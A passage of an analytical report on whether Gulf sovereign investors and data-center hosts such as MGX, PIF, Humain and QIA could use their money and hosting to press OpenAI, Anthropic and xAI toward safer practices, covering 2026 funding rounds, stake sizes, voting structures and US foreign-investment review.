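# Gulf sovereign wealth and data-center hosting as leverage over frontier AI developers

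## Who are the Gulf investors and hosts, and what do they supply?

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar own shares in some frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. These are chiefly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok), which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are also building data centers, the warehouses of computers on which such models run. No Gulf state has a frontier developer of its own, although several Gulf institutions train smaller models.

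If a leading AI model helped someone shut down hospitals or power grids, or if a developer lost control of one, the damage would spread beyond the United States. The Gulf states would bear some of it as countries, and more of it as shareholders. They don't decide how carefully anyone tests these models or when to release them, but they supply things that the people who make those decisions want. They might therefore be able to make that supply depend on how safely the developers behave. It's also possible that they can't, or that they would rather use their influence to get returns, chips and a place in the industry.

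Nearly all the relevant contracts are private. Outsiders learn about them from company announcements, state news agencies and press reports that rely on unnamed people, and these sources are not equally reliable.

### What a frontier developer buys

A frontier developer needs capital, chips, electricity and sites. It needs capital because the other three are expensive and must be paid for early. Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing by mid-2026, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. A site includes land, buildings, permits and a grid connection. In many places, the permits and grid connection take longer to get than the building takes to construct.

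Gulf states can supply money, power, land and quick permits, but not chips. They buy chips, the most expensive part of a data center, from American firms under US government rules, and have to wait for them like other buyers.

The industry measures data centers by the electricity they draw. A current top-end GPU uses roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding servers, networking and cooling. At that rate, a megawatt (a thousand kilowatts) runs about 500 chips, and a gigawatt (a thousand megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor) runs about 500,000. The conversion is rough. Newer chips draw more power and do far more work, so a gigawatt in 2028 will run fewer chips but provide more computing than a gigawatt today. Some announcements count only the computers' load, while others count the whole site's. Most of the large figures are for planned capacity.

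In late 2026, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund made two loans to Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, that show how costs divide between chips and grid equipment. As Arab News reported, one loan of up to SR1.1 billion (about $290 million) helps to buy and install some 12,500 GPUs with a load of around 25 megawatts. The other, of up to SR1.4 billion (about $370 million), pays for substations, transmission and grid connections that could serve up to a gigawatt. That is roughly $12 million of borrowing per megawatt for chips and $0.4 million for grid equipment. The ratio is only a rough guide, because these are loan amounts rather than full prices and the second loan excludes power plants and buildings. Still, grid equipment is a small part of what a data center costs, so any leverage it gives a host over a developer comes from how slow it is to get elsewhere.

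The computers' purpose also matters. *Training* builds a model. For weeks or months, a very large number of chips adjust the billions of numbers (the "weights") that determine how the model responds. Traditionally, the chips must be close together and connected by fast links, because they constantly exchange results. Training produces a file that the developer can copy and move. *Inference* is running the finished model for users. Each request is small and separate, so a developer can spread inference over many sites and shift it when one fails.

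"The Gulf hosts frontier AI" could refer to training or to inference, and the two give a host quite different amounts of influence. A host that cut off a training run could delay the next model. If it cut off inference, the developer would lose some customers and revenue until the work moved elsewhere, but it would have made most of its decisions about testing before the model was serving customers. The distinction has become less clear because developers now do a good deal of training by having a model attempt tasks and scoring the attempts, which uses hardware in much the same way as inference.

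### Who controls the money and the buildings

Nearly all the relevant investors and hosts in the UAE belong to Abu Dhabi, the emirate that holds most of the country's oil. Mubadala is the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) with the largest role in AI, and it reported a portfolio of $385 billion for 2025. G42, the country's main AI company, builds and runs data centers and sells computing through its cloud division, Core42. In March 2024 an Abu Dhabi government council on AI set up a dedicated investment firm, MGX, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

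MGX is the most important Gulf investor here because it holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. When it launched, The Edge Malaysia cited unnamed people as saying that new capital from the Abu Dhabi government would pay for its first deals. MGX no longer invests only state money. In July 2026 it announced that its first fund had raised $49 billion from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi’s MGX raises Dh180 billion from institutional, elite investors* (2026). Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX secures $50B for AI investments*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the investors included other sovereign funds from the region.

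Outside investors expect their money back with a profit. By October the MGX board was discussing whether to sell some holdings to pay these investors early, according to the state news agency WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's third board meeting of 2026* (2026). A fund manager with clients has less room to pass up a profitable deal on principle than a ruler who spends his own state's money.

The Tahnoon in that headline is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president. He is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, national security adviser of the UAE and chairman of MGX. In 2024 he also chaired G42 and another Abu Dhabi state fund, ADQ, according to Robert Mogielnicki, a scholar of Gulf political economy (*The Emergent Gulf Sovereign Wealth Fund-Global Tech Nexus*). Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, is vice-chairman of MGX. The investor and the host are formally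 separate companies with overlapping leadership. If Abu Dhabi wanted to attach the same demand to both its money and its electricity supply, it would not have to get rival ministries to agree first.

G42 also has American owners. Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) lists Mubadala, the US private equity firm Silver Lake and Microsoft as investors, and reports that G42 was in exploratory talks to raise billions more. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. A US rule of July 2026 gives G42 and Core42 easy access to advanced chips, but that easy access lapses in April 2027 unless they become US companies or win a new approval. Export-control specialists interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) said they had never seen such a clause and did not know how a company would satisfy it.

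The Saudi structure is simpler. Mohammed bin Salman, the crown prince and prime minister, chairs the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund (PIF (2026)). PIF launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centers, sell computing and develop models, including an Arabic one named ALLaM, and later folded an older AI company into it, as PIF announced. The crown prince also chairs Humain.

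Since 1 November 2026, PIF has owned 51% of Humain and the state-controlled oil company Aramco has owned 49%. Aramco is contributing about SR9.9 billion ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, along with its own AI and computing assets, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. Aramco also plans to use Humain's services in its oil, gas and chemicals operations. Humain invested $3 billion in the frontier developer xAI in early 2026 and now holds SpaceX shares in return.

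Humain aims to have 3 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030, enough for about 1.5 million of today's chips. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, told EnterpriseAM (*Aramco closes Humain stake*, 2026) that the company plans to sign up customers first, then use their contracts to attract lenders and outside investors, so that shareholders don't have to fund the whole expansion. This would give Humain a strong reason to keep those customers happy, since its borrowing would depend on their contracts.

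Qatar comes into this mostly as an investor. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority or QIA, holds stakes in Anthropic and xAI.

### Why oil states want AI assets

Gulf governments have spent years looking for other sources of income because oil revenue will not last forever. Many now think AI is a good candidate, partly because data centers can turn the energy they already have into computing power they can sell abroad. A white paper from the UAE Embassy in Washington (2024) described the country as moving from oil and gas to data and "compute". The same year, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, PIF's governor, argued that abundant energy and political will made Saudi Arabia a natural AI hub outside the United States.

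Saudi Arabia's official target is for AI to contribute 12% of its GDP by the end of the decade, and the UAE's is 40% by 2031, according to *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026). There is no settled way to measure AI's contribution to GDP, so I read these targets as statements of intent.

The funds also want to make money, and their record in technology is mixed. PIF and Mubadala both put large sums into the $93 billion Vision Fund that the Japanese company SoftBank launched in 2017. The fund later lost heavily on the office-rental company WeWork. Mogielnicki thinks Gulf governments have since become dissatisfied with returns "at the margins of the tech sector" and want the industry to come to them. Prestige is another motive, because an important Gulf company at the frontier would show that a country can matter in AI without being the United States or China.

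All of these motives give a Gulf state reasons to ask for things unrelated to safety. *Access* here means what a financier or host gets for itself: chips, computing capacity, use of the models, equity, or political favor in Washington.

### Leverage, and what would count as using it for safety

Suppose a landlord rents a shop to a café and wants the café's owner to have the gas oven inspected every year. The café earns $50,000 a year there and would earn $45,000 in an empty shop across the street. The landlord can insist on things that cost the owner up to $5,000 a year, because beyond that the café would earn more by moving.

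*Leverage* is the ability to change what someone does by offering, withholding or withdrawing something they need. A party's *outside option* is what it gets if the deal fails. If a deal is worth V to a developer and its outside option is worth O, the developer will accept demands that reduce the deal's value to it by at most V − O. When other investors offer the same money on the same terms, V − O is close to zero, even if the investment is large.

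If the landlord also wants free coffee and a share of the profits, those come out of the same $5,000. Access and safety compete in the same way, even when nobody thinks of them as opposed, because a state that uses its bargaining power to get chips and equity has less left for anything else, including safety.

A *safety condition* is a term that makes money or hosting depend on how a developer tests, secures, reports on or paces its models. Four kinds of behavior count:

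- Testing means checking, before release and preferably during training, whether a model can help with serious crimes such as cyberattacks or weapons-making, and whether it stays within its instructions.
- Security means protecting the weights from theft, and keeping the model itself from reaching systems it has no business in.
- Incident reporting means telling a regulator, an investor or the public when something has gone wrong.
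- Pausing means holding back a training run or a release until the developer has dealt with a known danger.

Many reasonable demands fall outside this. A requirement to keep Emirati data in the Emirates is about sovereignty. A promise not to resell chips to China serves American export policy, and a developer could keep that promise and still test its models poorly.

For a Gulf state to have leverage over safety, five things have to be true together:

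1. The developer needs the resource and can't replace it soon at a similar price. (There is no equally good shop across the street.)
2. The supplier has a legal or physical means to withhold it. A landlord whose lease says nothing about ovens can't evict anyone over one, and a shareholder who has already paid for its shares can't ask for the money back.
3. The threat is credible. An eviction would leave the landlord with an empty shop and a mortgage, and the café owner knows this.
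4. Someone can check compliance. An oven inspection leaves a certificate. It is much harder for an outsider to tell whether a developer tested a model thoroughly or went through the motions.
5. The supplier wants safety, and wants it enough to give up some access for it.

Most of these are matters of degree, but strength on one doesn't make up for a complete failure on another. A state that supplied half of a developer's computing and didn't care about safety would have a great deal of leverage but no effect on safety.

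Offers are easier than threats in one respect, because a fund that offers extra money for extra testing only has to convince the developer that it will pay, not that it would withdraw. The fund still needs a developer that wants the money, a way to check the work, and a reason to spend the money on testing rather than on more shares.

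## How much do frontier developers depend on Gulf money?

By late 2026 Anthropic and SpaceX could do without Gulf money fairly easily. OpenAI could probably do without it too, but less easily, because it was struggling to fill a funding round in which UAE investors were likely to be the largest backers. Gulf investors supplied only a small part of what these companies raised during the year, probably a few percent, but even that can matter a great deal to a company that has trouble raising the rest.

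### The funding rounds of 2026

A private company raises money in rounds by selling new shares to investors it chooses. The share price implies a valuation for the whole company, either before the new money goes in ("pre-money") or after ("post-money"). When a company lists on a stock exchange, it sells shares to the public for the first time, after which anyone can trade them.

*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (NDTV and Varghese, 2026) describes MGX's part in the private rounds. The figures for the two listings come from HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. The source for OpenAI's November funding is *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, a Reuters story carried by CNA.

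| 2026 | Developer | Raised | Valuation | Gulf investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | xAI | $20 billion | Not disclosed | MGX; Humain ($3 billion) |
| February | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX, as co-lead |
| March | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | MGX, as co-lead |
| May | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX |
| June | SpaceX, listing | $75 billion, later $86 billion | $1.77 trillion | MGX and Humain own shares; any purchases in the listing itself are unknown |
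| November | OpenAI, first part of a round of up to $20 billion | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion (pre-money) | MGX and other UAE investors |
| November | Anthropic, listing and private sale | $107.3 billion | $1.5 trillion | MGX |

Humain's $3 billion is the only Gulf contribution in the table with a known size. It made up 15% of xAI's January round, but Humain's share of the merged company must be far smaller. The sizes of QIA's stakes in Anthropic and xAI aren't public.

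An investor can co-lead a round without supplying much of the money. MGX co-led OpenAI's March round but supplied less than a tenth of it, and perhaps much less. Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The full round was $122 billion, and adding that to $730 billion gives the reported valuation of $852 billion, so the three commitments were part of the round. They left $12 billion for all the other investors, including MGX.

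*Anthropic IPO Preview*, a page from the research vendor AllMind, lists the Singaporean sovereign fund GIC and the American investment firm Coatue as the leads of Anthropic's February round. MGX also co-led that round. Four American investment firms led the May round, which included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier.

### Estimating the Gulf share

NDTV reported in July that MGX plans to invest about $10 billion a year over the next few years, and that AI companies had raised $416.6 billion so far in 2026. Half a year of MGX's planned investment, about $5 billion, would be 1.2% of that half-year total.

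Even the corrected figure is a poor measure of dependence. MGX's budget also covers data centers, software companies and drug discovery, so frontier developers get only part of it. But the figure leaves out Humain, QIA and the other Abu Dhabi funds. It is also planned spending, and MGX may have spent faster in a year when its three main AI holdings all sought funding.

It is more useful to compare Gulf money with what the frontier developers raised. The four private rounds from January to May total $237 billion. If MGX had put a whole year's $10 billion into them, it and Humain, with its $3 billion, would have supplied 5.5%. Adding the November money and both listings brings the total to about $440 billion, of which the same $13 billion is 3%, and twice as much Gulf money would be 6%. The total somewhat overstates AI funding, since SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, and about $2 billion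 of the Anthropic money went to founders who sold some of their shares.

Dependence can also be estimated from the size of the stakes. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic at the first day's closing price of $97.17, according to Varghese. An unrealised gain is the difference between what shares are worth and what the owner paid, before any sale. Sloan, in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*, reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders owned about 1.3% of the company, worth about $24 billion at the same price. At that valuation, $20 billion is about 1.1% of Anthropic.

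MGX's whole stake is larger than its gain, because it includes what MGX paid. If MGX paid $5 billion, its shares were worth $25 billion, or 1.4% of the company. If it paid $10 billion, it held 1.6%. The gain also shrank quickly. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* reported that Anthropic's shares had fallen to $82.79 by 25 November, which would leave MGX with a gain of roughly $16 billion whether it paid $5 billion or $10 billion.

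Anthropic's prospectus is consistent with these estimates. US rules require a company to name, in the prospectus it publishes before listing, anyone who owns more than 5% of its voting shares. No Gulf holder reached that level at Anthropic. This is weak evidence, though, because 5% of a $1.5 trillion company is $75 billion, so a Gulf fund could have owned $50 billion of Anthropic without being named.

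We also can't infer from a stake's value how much money the developer received. In 2024 DAMAC, the Dubai property group of the billionaire Hussain Sajwani, paid $50 million for Anthropic shares that had belonged to the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The money went to FTX's estate, not to Anthropic. Sajwani now values his stake, the largest disclosed private Gulf holding in Anthropic, at about $3 billion. Forbes values it at $1.9 billion, or about 0.1% of the company, with nearly three-quarters of it coming from the FTX purchase (both valuations are in Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*).

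### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic could have replaced MGX or any other Gulf buyer in its November share sale at once and at the same price. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, according to Hindustan Times, and Anthropic's bankers warned that some buyers would get fewer than they expected. Investors often exaggerate their orders when they expect to receive only a fraction, so true demand was smaller. But even if it was only half of what they ordered, it still exceeded the number of shares on offer. Anthropic sold the shares for $83, above the range of $70 to $78 that it had first proposed.

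Alongside the listing, Anthropic arranged a private sale of $26 billion in shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and the chip designers AMD and Nvidia. Nvidia is due to buy $10 billion of those shares. Anthropic spends much of its money on chips and cloud services from suppliers like these, which gives them a reason to invest that a Gulf fund mostly lacks.

Anthropic also had a great deal of money before it listed. On 30 June, it had $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to its prospectus, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Press reports that gave its cash as $112 billion left out the short-term investments, while those that gave $131 billion included them. Anthropic still had nearly all of the $141.1 billion it had ever raised.

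A later version of the prospectus updated the figures to 30 September. The total had barely changed, with $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. The listing and the private sale then added about $105 billion before fees, bringing the total to roughly $237 billion, less whatever Anthropic has spent since September. As of 30 September, Anthropic could also borrow $14.8 billion from its banks.

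Anthropic has promised to spend much more than this. thezvi put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on the first public prospectus. The later version gives $900.9 billion for all contractual obligations, most of them for computing, according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic's need for investors is less urgent than that total suggests, because only $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Some of the contracts also have termination rights or depend on the supplier delivering the capacity.

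Anthropic could therefore pay the first year's obligations more than three times over from money it already has. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level of about $17 billion, it would come to $68 billion over the same year, almost enough to pay them by itself. The period up to 2030 is less certain, because Anthropic's money covers about half of what is due and the rest has to come from revenue, loans or new shares. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would have to go back to investors when they were less keen to invest. Gulf funds might matter to it again then, but they would be competing with the whole stock market and with lenders, since Anthropic already sells bonds, rated one notch below investment grade.

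SpaceX is in a similar position. It raised $86 billion in its June listing and can sell more shares. It also earns money by leasing computing capacity to others, including Anthropic under a deal that could reach $120.5 billion. Humain's $3 billion was a substantial contribution to xAI in January, but it equals only about 3.5% of what SpaceX raised in June.

### OpenAI's hard-to-fill round

OpenAI had more trouble raising money that autumn. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* that OpenAI had announced the price itself and had no lead investor, who would normally negotiate it. MGX was discussing a group of UAE funds that might invest as much as $10 billion. OpenAI was also talking to the American asset manager BlackRock and several other investors.

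Some investors objected to the valuation, and in late October OpenAI cut it to $1.25 trillion. UAE investors and Coatue were by then leading the round, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). A week later, with AI shares falling and some investors reducing their commitments, OpenAI cut the round's target to about $20 billion. The Financial Times reported that UAE investors, including MGX, would probably be the largest backers and that OpenAI would get an option to lease new computing capacity in the region, according to a summary in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026).

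OpenAI closed the first $11 billion on 6 November. On 1 December it was still struggling to raise the rest and had given investors more time to decide, according to Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» تواجه صعوبة في جمع 20 مليار دولار* (2026), again citing the Financial Times. Nearly all of this comes from unnamed people, and OpenAI's investors had reasons to talk the price down. But OpenAI lowered both the price and the target, which it would hardly have done if demand had been strong.

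Nobody has published the UAE's part of the $11 billion. The $10 billion that MGX was discussing in early October would be half of a $20 billion round, but the UAE funds may have committed much less after the price and the target changed. Either way, their share of this round is probably several times their share of the year's total fundraising.

If OpenAI had lost its UAE investors, it might have found others at a lower valuation. At a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, investors who put in $20 billion get 20/(1,250 + 20), or 1.57%, of the company. Suppose that without the UAE, OpenAI had to drop to $1 trillion to raise the same sum. The new investors would then get 20/(1,000 + 20), or 1.96%, and the existing shareholders would give up an extra 0.39% of OpenAI, worth $4 billion to $5 billion. That is V − O for this deal, the most the UAE could have asked for before OpenAI would have been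 better off without its money.

The trillion-dollar figure is invented, but a further cut is plausible. Some analysts think OpenAI may have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. The calculation also omits effects that are harder to measure. A lower valuation would make employees' shares worth less and give investors a lower starting point for pricing OpenAI when it lists. Four or five billion dollars would pay for a great deal of testing and outside inspection, but it might not make up for a long delay to a flagship model at a company that forecasts $105 billion of revenue in 2027. Even in this case, the UAE's money would probably not have been enough to secure a pause.

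I suspect OpenAI could have managed without the UAE for some months, but would have had to slow its spending or accept a lower price before long. It raised $122 billion in March and pitched the new round to investors as an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing. If that description is right, OpenAI could have cancelled the round rather than accept a condition it disliked. But its operating loss was about $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, against $567 million at Anthropic, as Al Bayan reported. At that rate, $11 billion would last less than eleven weeks, or somewhat longer in practice because the loss includes pay in shares, which uses no cash. OpenAI also has no official credit rating, so it can't easily borrow at a low rate.

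### Can the Gulf funds keep paying?

A Gulf fund's leverage as an investor depends on having cash to invest. Much of the Gulf's investment money began as oil and gas revenue. A war in the region tends to increase that revenue by raising oil prices, but it may also reduce it by preventing tankers from leaving. The Iran war also gave Gulf governments other expenses, including repairs to damaged data centers. The funding rounds don't show the net effect on how much the Gulf funds could invest.

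Abu Dhabi kept investing through MGX, which joined Anthropic's round in May and closed its $49 billion fund in the summer, $4 billion above its target. In November MGX put more money into both OpenAI and Anthropic. These investments are weaker evidence about oil revenue than they seem, because MGX could use outside investors' money to keep investing at the same pace while Abu Dhabi's own contribution shrank.

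Saudi Arabia may have less to spare. PIF is sharing the cost of Humain with Aramco and, if Humain's plans work out, with lenders. This could mean that PIF is short of cash, or only that it wants to spread its risk. Either way, Humain is more likely to spend its next few billion dollars on its own data centers than on shares of a frontier developer.

Even at their full size, the Gulf's budgets are no longer large compared with what developers need. MGX plans to spread its $49 billion over many companies and several years, and that total is less than half of what Anthropic raised in November.

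### Mid-2025 and late 2026

Gulf investors would have had more leverage over Anthropic in mid-2025 than in late 2026. In mid-2025 the company was last valued at $61.5 billion, and in 2025 as a whole it spent $7.3 billion on computing and took in $4.6 billion in revenue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a memo that summer that staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf capital. A $10 billion investment would have been 16% of Anthropic's valuation and more than twice its 2025 revenue. In late 2026 the same amount was about 0.7% of its valuation, and Anthropic earned that much revenue in eight weeks.

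OpenAI's need for Gulf money grew during 2026. In March, three companies alone had promised it $110 billion, but by December it was struggling to raise the last $9 billion of a much smaller round. Anthropic's listing had made this worse, since the two companies draw on many of the same investors and Anthropic had just raised more than $100 billion from the market.

OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027. If the listing goes well, it will be able to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic does, and the UAE will lose most of the bargaining power its money gave it this autumn. A fund that wanted to attach a safety condition to an investment in OpenAI would do best to ask before the listing and before sending the money.

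## What can a Gulf shareholder make a developer do?

A Gulf shareholder has very little legal power over a developer. A Gulf fund can vote its Anthropic or SpaceX shares, but it has too few to decide anything, and OpenAI's investors don't choose its directors. A fund could bargain for stronger rights before it invests, but the rights that would help most with safety are also the most likely to bring the deal before CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for national-security risk. The fund's remaining leverage is the prospect of more money later, which can make a company listen even when the fund has no right to be heard.

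### The tools an investor can use

Investors can influence a company in several ways, most of which depend on a contract signed before the money arrives.

| Tool | What it gives the investor | What is public about Gulf deals with developers |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | A say in electing directors and on shareholder proposals | Gulf funds own shares, with little voting power |
| Board or observer seat | A director votes on major decisions; an observer attends without a vote | None disclosed |
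| Information rights | Regular accounts, and sometimes technical reports | None disclosed |
| Side letter | A private promise to one investor, outside the main contract | None disclosed |
| Staged money | Installments that depend on agreed milestones | None disclosed |
| Loan covenant | A borrower's promise; if the borrower breaks it, the lender can demand early repayment | None disclosed |
| Future money | Influence that comes from the company's hope of more funding | Anthropic's chief executive discussed it in a 2025 memo |

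The empty entries are weak evidence that the investors lack these rights. Side letters are meant to be private, and an investor the size of MGX usually gets to see at least a private company's accounts. A board seat would be harder to hide, because a company has to name its directors when it goes public.

Developers accept conditions from investors they need. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $33 billion, some of which depends on milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a page from Augment, which deals in private-company shares. Amazon also supplies much of Anthropic's computing, so it had more to bargain with than a fund that brings only cash. Anthropic has also raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. A lender could in principle attach a safety covenant to such a note, but it would normally lose the covenant on conversion and keep only a shareholder's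 rights.

SoftBank's first Vision Fund shows what a Gulf investor could get when the other side badly needed its money. PIF committed $45 billion, nearly half of the total, and press reports at the time said it could veto any investment above $3 billion. In late 2018 SoftBank was planning to put about $16 billion into WeWork. PIF and Mubadala reportedly objected, technology shares were falling, and SoftBank settled for investing a further $2 billion of its own money.

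PIF could ask for a veto because SoftBank couldn't have raised a fund of that size without PIF's money. MGX supplied less than a tenth of OpenAI's March round. PIF's veto also covered only what SoftBank bought with the fund's money. It gave PIF no influence over how WeWork ran its business, and a safety condition would require something closer to that kind of influence.

### What 3% of Anthropic can block

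Anthropic's voting rules come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October. The company has five classes of common stock and offered only one of them to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes what each class does:

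- Class A is the ordinary stock that public investors buy. Each share has one vote.
- Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters. It belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board.
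- Class N has no general vote and is mainly for strategic partners.
- Class E gives employees votes on a few special matters and no claim on profits.

Class A holders together have the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A fund with 3% of Class A therefore has 3% × 49.9%, or about 1.5%, of the general vote. Each founder personally holds 3.2% of Class A after the listing and, by the same arithmetic, 1.6% of the total vote.

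A fund with 3% of the whole company would have somewhat more voting power, because many of Anthropic's shares aren't in Class A. Each founder's holding is worth about 1.3% of the company but makes up 3.2% of Class A, which implies that Class A is around 40% of the company. At that ratio, a fund with 3% of Anthropic, all of it in Class A, would own about 7.4% of the class and cast about 3.7% of the general vote. The 5% threshold at which a prospectus must name a voting shareholder was also closer to $30 billion of Class A stock than to $75 billion, the value of 5% of the whole company.

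If this fund proposed that Anthropic let outside inspectors test every model before release, and every other Class A holder agreed, the proposal would get 49.9% of the vote and fail if the founders opposed it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders are enough to defeat it, because a majority of them directs the whole Class F vote. For the same reason, the fund couldn't block a merger or any other general measure that four founders wanted. Buying more shares wouldn't help, because the Class F vote stays at 50.1% however many Class A shares Anthropic issues.

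The fund couldn't change the board either. The trust picks the majority of directors, and the founders' vote decides the other seats. Someone who wanted Anthropic to change course would have to persuade the trustees or the founders, and persuading the trustees might not be enough. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body. The trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, only through the directors it elects.

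Even Google and Amazon, which supply Anthropic with computing as well as money, hold Class N shares without general voting rights. A Gulf fund that asked for them would be asking for more than Google and Amazon have.

A Gulf shareholder has one legal route that doesn't depend on winning a vote. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. Delaware law lets anyone with at least $2 million of shares in a listed company of this kind sue over whether the directors did so. But the law protects directors who were informed and had no personal interest in the matter, unless no sensible person could have approved the decision. A fund could probably win only if the board had ignored a danger altogether.

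The founders' control will end at some point. Once most of them have left and the Class F share has gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Ordinary shareholders would presumably have more influence over the seats the trust doesn't fill, but they could replace only some of the directors each year.

All of this protects Anthropic from bad demands as well as good ones, because a Gulf fund that wanted less testing or an earlier release would lose the same votes.

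### OpenAI and SpaceX

At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has the control that the founders and the trust share at Anthropic. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group, the company whose shares investors own, and can remove them at any time. The foundation then held about 26% of the company. Microsoft held about 27% but got no power to appoint a director.

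The foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or stop its release. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' gains or losses, when deciding safety and security questions. MGX could warn the committee that a model was dangerous, but so could anyone else, and MGX's warning shouldn't be given more weight because of the size of its stake. In practice, though, directors may find it hard to ignore an investor whose money the company needs.

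SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If Humain made a request about how xAI tests Grok, the outcome would depend on whether Musk agreed.

### When shareholder rights lead to a US review

CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, can clear a deal, require changes to it or refer it to the president, who can block it. It can review any deal that might give a foreign investor control of a US business. Under the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), it can also review some smaller investments in sensitive businesses.

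A business is sensitive if it deals in critical technologies (broadly, those on US export-control lists), certain critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier developer probably qualifies, if only because many people tell its chatbot about their health and finances, but that depends on what data the company keeps and how CFIUS classifies it.

No minimum stake applies. Under FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, a foreign investor in a sensitive business comes under review if it gets any one of these:

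- access to important technical information that isn't public
- a board seat, an observer seat or the right to nominate a director
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about critical technologies, sensitive data or critical infrastructure.

"Substantive decisions" include those about research and development, supply arrangements, and physical and cyber security for critical technologies. In one example in the regulations, CFIUS can review an investor's 4% stake in a company that runs a port terminal because the investor can approve or reject the terminal's customers.

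Many safety conditions would have a similar effect at an AI company. A fund that could hold back a release until a model passed its tests would be involved in deciding how the developer uses and releases its technology, and one that could insist on better protection for the weights would be involved in its security. An observer on the board would certainly count, and an observer on its safety committee might well count too. The rules make no exception for good motives, and a government might reasonably worry that a fund with a veto over releases would use the veto for purposes other than safety.

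The parts of the rule for minority stakes that cover technical information and technology decisions apply only to critical technologies or infrastructure, and it isn't obvious that every frontier model is a critical technology. If a model isn't one, a right to delay its release might fall outside the rule. But a very broad veto could still amount to control, and CFIUS can review foreign control of any US business.

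Reporting would be easier to arrange. In another of the regulations' examples, a fund buys 5% of a company that is developing a critical technology, and the company promises to tell the fund when it has finished a prototype. This notice doesn't count as access to technical information because it contains no technical details, according to FindLaw. By analogy, a developer could probably tell MGX that it had completed its pre-release tests. A full account of how a model got around its safeguards would be more useful for judging safety but also more likely to trigger a review.

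A CFIUS review doesn't necessarily block an investment, and a small investor often doesn't have to file in advance. According to eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*, one filing duty applies when an investor that is at least 49% state-owned buys 25% or more of the votes. No Gulf fund is close to that at a frontier developer, but CFIUS can still open a review later if nobody filed. A developer that can get the same money without a review has a good reason to offer a Gulf fund only plain shares.

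### G42 and Cerebras

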